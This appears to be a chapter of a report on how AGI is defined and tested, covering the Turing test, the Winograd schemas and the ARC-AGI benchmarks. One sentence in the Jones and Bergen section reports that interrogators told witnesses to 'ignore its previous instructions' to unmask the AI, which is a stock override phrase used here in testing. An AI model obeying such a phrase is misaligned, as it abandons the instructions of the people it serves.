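The test is close to what employers care about, but Ng does not say how many jobs a system must do. An AI that handled calls perfectly for a week would pass the test as he words it, but we would learn little about whether it could run a payroll or plan a conference. Using many judges and many jobs would make the result much more meaningful, but the test would also cost much more. Nobody appears to have run it on Astra.

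In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building its own tools. It predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages, starting with systems that work effectively in one domain under close supervision. Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra had reached the first stage.

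Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance and sticking to them. But Forrester did the scoring itself, and it admitted that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that collaboration was the weak part. It also sells advice on AI, and its post ends by inviting clients to book a session. Most importantly, few other people would call a system general because it works in one domain under close supervision. Fixing a test in advance stops its owner from changing the criteria later, but other people can still reject them.

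### Comparing the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, set out a procedure for judging definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. It has five criteria:

- Testability: could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- Breadth: must the system do well in many different domains, or transfer what it knows to new conditions?
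- Autonomy: is it clear whether the system must act on its own initiative?
- Comparison: is it clear which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- Stability: will the rule mean the same thing later, with no changes after the results are in?

Aguilera Briones grouped definitions into families by what they count as an achievement, and rated an example of each as high, partial or low. Aguilera Briones also drew on common arguments to compose a strong claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The last column of the table gives the verdict on this claim.

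| Family | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Graded levels (DeepMind, 2023) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
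| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Only the family of definitions with the lowest ratings could be used to certify the claim, because the phrase "well-educated adult" can set two very different standards. A system might write better essays and solve harder equations than most graduates but forget each conversation when it ends. It could pass a test made of the tasks it does better than a graduate, but it would fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires matching the graduate across the whole range of abilities. People who hear the claim may think a system has met this harder standard.

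Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, did all the scoring and wrote the claim they were tested against. The paper discloses this, along with a professional interest in the policy conclusions, and notes that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts in the last column do not apply to Astra. For example, the verdict for Chollet's family of definitions relied partly on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which scored 24 percent on an earlier ARC benchmark. The finding that the answer depends on the definition is more likely to last, because it follows from the wording of the definitions.

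One objection to the strict families is that they may also shift the standard, this time upward, by demanding a human-like memory or the ability to solve unusual puzzles from a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid for. Aguilera Briones grants that this objection has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, a choice people should make openly while disclosing their interests.

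The procedure therefore includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies a pass, whether outsiders can check or appeal against it, and who may revise it. These questions are useful even if one distrusts the ratings. In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the charter, stood to gain from a pass, and chose which work benchmarks to publish. It also changed some of Astra's results after the launch. According to Live Science, it cut the published rate at which the model made things up from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then changed it back, and two Stanford researchers criticised the revision. That may have been an honest correction, but a test with consequences should not leave such changes to the company that built the model.

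### Could more evidence settle it?

Some researchers think the evidence was already sufficient before Astra. In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They relied on the broad performance of language models, including their success on the Turing test.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes what AGI has historically meant. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that doing well on familiar tests is weak evidence of that ability, particularly when developers train on similar material. Chen and colleagues could answer that Turing's standard is more than fifty years older than Legg and Hutter's.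 Each side can therefore cite an old text when accusing the other of changing the definition.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason about people as we do. On its own, this argument has the same fault as the complaint that Deep Blue merely searched through moves, since no improvement in a machine's performance could answer it.

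Their other evidence, a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, is more useful. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. A test could incorporate this objection by including questions that nobody should answer with confidence and deducting marks for confident answers. A better system could then overcome it.

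Others believe that no amount of evidence will end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as those of art and politics. Competent people endlessly dispute the proper use of these concepts because applying the word is also a form of praise. Two parents may agree about a school's exam results, class sizes and bullying but disagree about whether it is a good school, because they want different things for their children. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI resembles such concepts, but does not claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. Two people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI if one thinks learning from experience is the core of intelligence and the other cares about finished work.

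One response is to stop talking about intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would measure generality instead. Let f(t) be a system's performance on a task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, which states how likely we are to draw each one. The system's generality is then its expected performance on a task drawn from Q:

E(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q.

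The measure requires neither a fixed list of tasks nor the assumption that something called intelligence underlies the scores. It would therefore suit a test with hidden tasks, like the annual event that Metaculus considered.

But people would still have to agree on Q, and those who disagree about what matters would disagree about how to weight the tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.4 on tasks where it must learn something unfamiliar, and the pass mark is 0.75. If Q consists of 80 percent office tasks, the system scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and passes. If the two kinds are equally common, it scores 0.65 and fails.

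Dhar and colleagues recognise that two systems with the same average can fail in different places, one only on the hardest tasks and the other on some easy ones. They therefore add a measure of how tightly a system's successes cluster at the easy end of the difficulty scale. This measure would make a poor pass mark by itself. Under their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets a lower generality score than one that solves every task only up to difficulty 5, because its successes are more spread out.

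### Agreeing on a test for a purpose

Choosing weights is much easier when we know what the test is for. Suppose a government wants to start paying for retraining once AI can replace remote workers. It could draw fifty remote jobs at random from its employment statistics, so that common jobs come up more often, and run something like Ng's test on each. Assessors would judge the work without knowing whether a person or the AI did it. The payments would begin if the AI matched skilled staff in at least forty of the fifty jobs.

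Marcus could accept that result and still deny that the system was AGI, perhaps because it could not cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brockman could accept it and say AGI had arrived years earlier. Both could keep their views of intelligence, because the payments depend only on remote work.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that people can act on a model's capabilities without settling whether it is AGI. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-defended systems, and it limited access to those capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

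The purpose also affects where to set the pass mark. Aguilera Briones designed the five criteria for settling disputes, and notes that a definition meant to trigger protective measures early can reasonably produce more false alarms. Forecasters would want a measure that follows a steady trend. So a regulator worried about cyberattacks and a labour ministry planning for unemployment shouldn't use the same threshold, and probably not the same tasks.

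People with different interests will still fight over the details. A company that would have to pay for the retraining has a reason to ask for fifty out of fifty, and a union has a reason to ask for twenty. But they would be bargaining about money and risk, which governments, companies and unions do all the time. Because each purpose needs its own test, they would also lose the common reference point that a single test would provide.

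## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas

In 2025 two researchers reported that a language model had passed the Turing test, but hardly anyone did anything differently. Nobody had settled the test's rules or said what should happen if a machine passed. The Winograd schemas, a set of puzzles that computer scientists designed to replace the Turing test, had much clearer rules and a cash prize. Machines passed those too, and two of the three designers concluded that the puzzles had not tested what they had intended to test.

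### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. He thought that answering the original question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without knowing which is which, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

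Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes, as summarised in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. Although this was only a prediction about computers, later writers often used it as a pass mark, according to Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. On that reading, a machine passes if it fools about 30 percent of its interrogators. Other researchers require that interrogators do no better than guessing, so the machine must fool about half of them. A program that fools 40 percent would pass only under the first rule.

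It isn't clear that Turing wanted anyone to run the game as a test. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) quotes his friend Robin Gandy, who remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy. Gandy said Turing wanted people to accept that computers could behave intelligently, and recalled him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Copeland notes that Turing had already described a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, so it was more than a passing joke. Turing may have wanted both to persuade people and to describe an experiment that somebody might run one day. Whatever he intended, he did not say how to choose the interrogators or how to motivate them.

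### Early contests

In 1990 Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test. It ran every year from 1991 to 2019. Rahimov and colleagues report that many of the chatbots relied on pre-written replies and simple rules. Critics complained that the contest rewarded deception and that its untrained judges decided too quickly.

In 1995, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wrote, "Passing the Turing Test is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence," a line Marcus quotes in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. One of their objections was that a machine passes when an experiment finds no difference between it and a person, which can happen because the machine is good or because the interrogators are bad. Interrogators who decided by tossing a coin would pass any machine.

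Marcus also recalls Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose creator called its victory in a 2014 Turing test a milestone. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, a clever choice because people don't expect wide knowledge or perfect English from a foreign child. When it could not answer a question, it changed the subject, asked a question of its own or made a joke. Marcus wrote in The New Yorker at the time that the victory mainly showed how easily we can fool others, and that the tricks are obvious to anyone who knows how such programs work.

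### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego made the first strong claim of a pass. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, the interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, sometimes as the interrogator and sometimes as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, and the median game had only eight messages.

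They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two sets of instructions each. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The other set added the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and uses some slang. The persona never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen chose it because it had done best among five prompts in an earlier trial.

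The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. If they had been guessing, the figure would be about 50 percent.

| System | All games | Prolific workers | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 27% | 18% |
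| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 25% | 17% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human, over the real person, in nearly three-quarters of games. They did much better against ELIZA and GPT-4o, so they were not simply guessing at random, which largely resolves Hayes and Ford's statistical worry. The table also shows how much the pass mark matters. If fooling interrogators 30 percent of the time is enough, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass without any persona, and even ELIZA comes close among the Prolific workers.

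Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 percent. This rule makes small experiments easier to pass than large ones. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games among the Prolific workers, or 42 percent, which is not significantly below half. With the same percentage over 760 games, it would have clearly failed. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above 50 percent in both groups, so its pass did not depend on the experiment being small.

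But a score of 73 percent is odd, because it means the interrogators could evidently detect a difference but mislabeled which was the human and which was the machine. Someone who always reversed their verdicts would have been right in 73 percent of those games. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a perfect imitator should score no more than 50 percent, and that a higher score indicates a badly run experiment. Another explanation is that people had the wrong idea of how a machine writes. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. If so, people might get better at spotting GPT-4.5 once they learned what to look for, even though the model itself had not changed.

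Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but they rarely did either. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence.

### Longer and stricter versions

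Rahimov and colleagues gave the same model an easy test and a harder one to find out how much the rules affect the result. In the easy test, a judge had two minutes in a single chat. In the harder one, the judge had five minutes and could compare the machine with a person. The judge and that person both earned a bonus if the judge was right, and a short quiz screened out people who had not read the instructions. When the model used a humanlike persona, 18 of 41 judges (44 percent) identified it correctly in the easy test, and 22 of 31 (71 percent) did so in the harder one.

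They concluded that the model had failed the harder test. Under the 70 percent rule, it failed by one judge, since 21 out of 31 is 68 percent. The model was also tiny by the standards of 2025, so its failure is weak evidence about GPT-4.5. Because the two tests differed in several ways at once, we can't tell which change helped the judges most.

Rahimov and colleagues also describe two tests of older models. In one with no time limit, interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time. In the other, which lasted about seven minutes, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten conversations. These results suggest that more time helps interrogators, but GPT-4.5 might have gone undetected for longer than its predecessors did.

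Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, without a time limit. Thirty-six people questioned the model and a human in Finnish, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish than English, and partly because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They had the model write its own role instructions so that the result would depend less on a researcher's skill at inventing a persona. Seventeen judges were right, sixteen were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed under the rule the researchers had registered beforehand.

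The judges asked only about five questions per game on average, so the games were a less thorough test than their length suggests. There were also so few judges that the result is consistent with people being right about two-thirds of the time. Judges did worse than chance when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They seemed to do better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

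Specialist judges may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Marcus says fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of that kind on a recent model, though a wager between inventor Ray Kurzweil and software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor includes rules for a long test.

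### Why little followed

The Turing test had never had a single agreed version. Experimenters had used one chat or two, allowed anything from two minutes to unlimited time, and disagreed about the pass mark. Jones and Bergen ran what they say most people regard as the standard version, but the sceptics had not agreed to it beforehand, so anyone who disliked the result could ask for a longer test with better judges.

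Nobody had promised to act if a machine passed, either. Turing had said only that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. Jones and Bergen describe the test as measuring whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which matters for fraud, misinformation and jobs that consist of short conversations. A legislature could have decided in advance that companies must label their chatbots once a machine passed. The objection that the machine was not really intelligent would then have been irrelevant.

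Those who did care about intelligence could easily discount the pass. Marcus calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility, and thinks the persona worked largely through tricks. He also says that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without a persona. GPT-4o did lose by two percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance, but GPT-4.5 did better than ELIZA even without the persona.

Jones and Bergen reply that it matters little whether the persona comes from a prompt, since developers could train a model to behave the same way. They also argue that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. That is a fair point, but someone who replies in fewer than five words gives an interrogator very little to examine, and the real person had only a few messages to show anything a machine could not.

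Melanie Mitchell's warning about exam scores applies here too, since a machine that chats sensibly for five minutes may lack abilities we would take for granted in a person. But Jones and Bergen cite her among those who thought the test would be harder if interrogators could compare the machine with a real person, and GPT-4.5 passed that version.

Hayes and Ford rejected the Turing test as a goal thirty years before a machine passed it, and Marcus had already made the same complaint about Goostman. The obvious accusation against the test's critics, that they thought less of it only after a machine had passed it, is therefore wrong about these three. It is fairer against anyone who treated the test as the great milestone until 2025 and then called it a party trick.

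In 2014 Marcus had proposed a test that would impress him more, a "comprehension challenge" in which a machine would have to understand a television programme as well as a person watching it for the first time. Nobody has fully built the test, and he estimates that a proper version would cost $25 million to $50 million, mostly because people would have to keep writing new questions and marking the answers. After Jones and Bergen's result, he offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance on it.

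### A test without interrogators

The Winograd Schema Challenge avoids many of these arguments because it has no interrogators to fool. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, developed it as an alternative to the Turing test. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known pair of sentences is:

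- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People see this at once, usually without noticing the ambiguity. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program apparently needs the knowledge that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

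The paired sentences also defeat simple shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun will choose the suitcase both times and get one answer right. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so this program should score 50 percent, the same as guessing. The designers also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

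Sentences that met all the conditions were hard to write. Davis produced most of the online collection himself, at about three pairs an hour, and it never grew much beyond 150 pairs. But anyone could mark the test by counting the right answers, and a machine did not have to pretend to be human.

Several researchers warned that this would not be enough. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email that Hofstadter sent to Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter, who had already seen chess fail as a test of intelligence, predicted that a prize would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one narrow puzzle "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

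Others suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

### The contest and its prize

Nuance Communications, a speech technology company, funded the Winograd Schema Challenge contest. Under the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules*, the first team to score 90 percent in both rounds would win $25,000. The top three programs that scored over 65 percent in the first round would win smaller prizes.

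The organisers also measured how well people did. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people were given a pool of pronoun problems and Winograd schemas, and 91 percent of their answers matched the intended ones. The organisers chose 60 problems for each round from those in the pool whose answers people agreed on very reliably. The contest therefore had a human baseline, a pass mark and a promised action before any machine took the test.

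Six systems entered the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2016. The first round used sentences from books and newspapers, which are easier to collect than Winograd schemas, and the best system scored 58 percent. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that no system reached the second round. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, so the programs did no better than chance on new ones.

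The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never ran a second time. Nuance later withdrew, and there was no longer a prize by the time a machine scored 90 percent on the schemas. The organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, now has a notice that they will award no cash prizes for any achievement.

### How language models passed

Kocijan and colleagues trace the rise in scores on the standard set of 273 published sentences. In 2018 a rule-based system became the first to beat chance on the full set, scoring 57 percent. In May 2019 Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5 percent with a language model further trained on similar problems. By November a team at the Allen Institute for AI had reached 90.1 percent, or 246 sentences, the minimum needed to reach 90 percent.

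The expert at Yudkowsky's conference was very confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90 percent on the Winograd schemas within two years, and seems to have been right, but only by months.

The team that reached 90.1 percent did not believe its result meant that machines had acquired common sense. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (*WinoGrande*, 2019) suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences, so they built a much larger test designed to remove them. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences and had three other workers check each question.

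They then used a language model to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple programs on random samples of these lists. If most of the programs could predict a problem's answer from its numbers, the problem probably contained a giveaway, so the researchers removed it. One such problem involved a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A program could answer it by matching "exciting" with "loved", without any knowledge of monkeys. About 12,300 of the 44,000 problems remained.

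People scored 94 percent on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79 percent. The researchers had also used these harder problems to train the model that reached 90.1 percent on the original schemas.

WinoGrande did not stay difficult for long, and by 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored 91 percent on it. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of the problems were poor. In one, about why a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, the text already stated which were square. More than half of the questions left after filtering no longer had their paired question, which had protected against simple shortcuts. The test is still in use, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4.

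Flaws in the original schemas explain only part of the high scores. An earlier analysis found that word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, well below 90 percent. Elazar and colleagues also blamed lenient scoring and training text that gave away answers. When they corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

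Special training does not explain every high score either, since GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 88 percent without further training on such puzzles. It may have seen some of the sentences, because Davis had put them on the web years earlier. But Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis does not cover models like GPT-3, which learned from ordinary text without being taught the task.

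### What the designers concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's three developers, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan, Marcus and others. They accepted that machines had largely overcome the test and that Hofstadter, Boutilier and the other early critics had been right. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, but it had not adequately tested common sense.

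They traced the failure to two assumptions, that any system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and that it could also act intelligently in general. They had argued for both, but now thought their arguments too weak. In particular, they had assumed that a machine would have to solve the trophy sentence as people seem to, by thinking about sizes and containers. A model trained on billions of words could apparently find the answer in other ways.

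This comes close to the bad argument against Deep Blue, that a machine does not count as intelligent if it reaches its answers by calculation. But Kocijan and colleagues also argued that AI systems still often failed at tasks requiring ordinary knowledge. A model that understands that large things do not fit into small containers should be able to use that fact when it follows a story about packing, plans how to load a van or controls a robot. Their examples date from 2022 or earlier, so they support the view that the test gave a false alarm then but are weak evidence about systems in 2026.

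The schemas also covered too little. They hardly touched on crafts or farming, and only one dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs. More sentences would have helped, but Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any collection of short questions of one kind could test common sense adequately. Developers can always collect similar questions and train a model on them.

They suggested that future tests might ask a system to read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or to carry out an unfamiliar task from spoken or written instructions. Another possibility was for a person to question the system and follow up on its answers. This would be harder to pass with a narrow trick, but it would bring back the interrogator and the arguments about who should ask the questions and for how long.

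## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

AI systems solved the Winograd schemas partly because developers could train them on similar questions. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test in which each puzzle follows a different rule, so that such preparation would be useless. The test, now called ARC-AGI, has had three versions. AI systems did badly on each version at first and much better later, and Chollet and his colleagues then released a harder one.

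### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because its makers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it enough training data.

He used this idea to explain the AI effect. If a person plays chess well, we can assume that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with a general ability that would also work for other things. A chess program may have acquired its skill in a different way. Chollet thought the intelligence involved was that of the researchers who wrote the program, and that people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the researchers' intelligence with the program it produced. He concluded that skill at a task can show intelligence only if the task is itself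 to learn new skills across a broad range.

This argument is better than the complaint that Deep Blue merely calculated, because it would not apply to a machine that learned unfamiliar things quickly. The argument also explains why Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. His measure accounts for how much practice the system needed and how much it knew at the start.

To compare people and machines fairly on this definition, a test should require only knowledge that everyone has. ARC-AGI relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and small numbers. Children usually have this knowledge by the age of four.

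### A puzzle and its solution

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if by gravity, or removing everything except the largest structure.

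A solver might work out the second of these rules by comparing the example pairs. In the first pair, the input has a red shape of nine cells at the top, with a blue shape of four cells and a green one of two cells below it. Only the red shape remains in the output, so the rule could be to keep the shape that is red, at the top or largest. In the second pair, a large blue shape at the top remains and a small red one disappears, which rules out colour. In the third pair, the largest shape remains even though it is at the bottom, which rules out position and leaves only size.

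The new grid contains a yellow shape of twelve cells and three smaller shapes. The correct answer keeps only the yellow shape, in its original place. The test taker must produce the whole grid and gets two attempts. The next puzzle may have nothing to do with size, so memorising this rule may not help a program solve it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

The first human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 came from only two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles and together solved all of them. A larger panel later averaged 64.2 percent on the public puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. A machine that scored 80 percent would therefore be well above or well below human level, depending on which people we compare it with.

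For several years machines scored far below both. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first competition, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did not help much. GPT-4.5, which later passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, scored only 10.3 percent. In the 2024 competition the best score was 53.5 percent. The main advance was test-time training, in which a program adjusts to each puzzle's examples during the test.

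In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, at about $200 per puzzle. o3 was a reasoning model, which works through a long series of steps before it answers. ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark had pinpointed when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. The organisation said systems like o3 had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but were very inefficient, and that AGI still needed new ideas. By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had scored above 90 percent, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

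A high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require a general system, though. Cognizant trained a tiny model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, and it solved about 76 percent of the public ones. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single graphics chip. o3 had almost the same score, but on hidden puzzles. Cognizant's model has seen only coloured grids, so it can't write a letter or add up a bill. Its makers produced the skill through a suitable design and plenty of practice material, which Chollet had hoped to prevent.

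### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. In some puzzles a symbol stands for something else, and in others several rules interact, or a rule applies differently depending on the context. The designers had studied where reasoning models failed and chose puzzles accordingly. They also removed the kinds of puzzle that the simple search programs of 2020 had solved. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

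More than 400 people helped to calibrate the test. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It reported a human score of 100 percent on that basis, although the average person scored 60 percent.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, it estimated that the o3 preview would get about 4 percent. The o3 model that OpenAI sold to the public got about 3 percent, according to an April forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Scores then rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition got 24 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54 percent at $31 per puzzle when the company Poetiq put it in a harness that repeatedly checked and improved its answers. By 2026, models from OpenAI and Google were approaching 90 percent, Push to Talk reported.

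The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argued that machines had overtaken people much earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9 percent for $1.90 per puzzle, while the post put the human baseline at around 50 percent. On some puzzles, only two to five of nine people had found the intended solution. The post suggested that these puzzles might have more than one valid answer. ARC Prize concedes that some are ambiguous, and says this is one reason test takers get two attempts.

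ARC Prize also came to doubt what the rising scores meant. When it tested a version of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct number code for the colours in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. In its technical report on the next version of the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Once the model has done this with millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles will be truly new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened with both earlier versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it.

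The colour code is weaker evidence than the ARC Prize Foundation suggests. The foundation had published a thousand training puzzles, and a model could have learned the code from those without practising on anything else.

The only promised action that depended on these scores was a $700,000 prize for the first team to reach 85 percent in the official competition. Competitors had to publish their methods, could not use models over the internet, and in 2025 had about $50 worth of computing per entry. These conditions excluded the commercial models with the highest scores, and nobody claimed the prize in 2024 or 2025. For 2026, the final year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, ARC Prize promised to pay it to the best team, whatever its score.

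### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with simple video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the starting scores as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and does not know the goal. For example, a player might discover that pressing a key moves a small square, which can push some blocks but not others. The player might then notice that a door opens when a block covers a certain spot, and guess that the goal is to get through the door. The next level would add to these rules. Chollet's team wanted to test whether a system could explore, work out how things behave, choose a goal and plan how to reach it.

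There are 135 games, 25 of which anyone can play as a demonstration. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practising on the public ones should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim "Humans score 100%" therefore means that at least two testers finished each game, not that the average person finished them all. OpenAI later used the game records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

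In *momom2's Shortform*, the LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100 percent for humans and less than 1 percent for machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked their measure to get the result they wanted. The human figure does overstate how well people did, but the scoring method shows that the machines did fail.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes, because Chollet's theory is about how efficiently a system learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

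(h / a)², with a maximum of 1.15.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. ARC Prize squared the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

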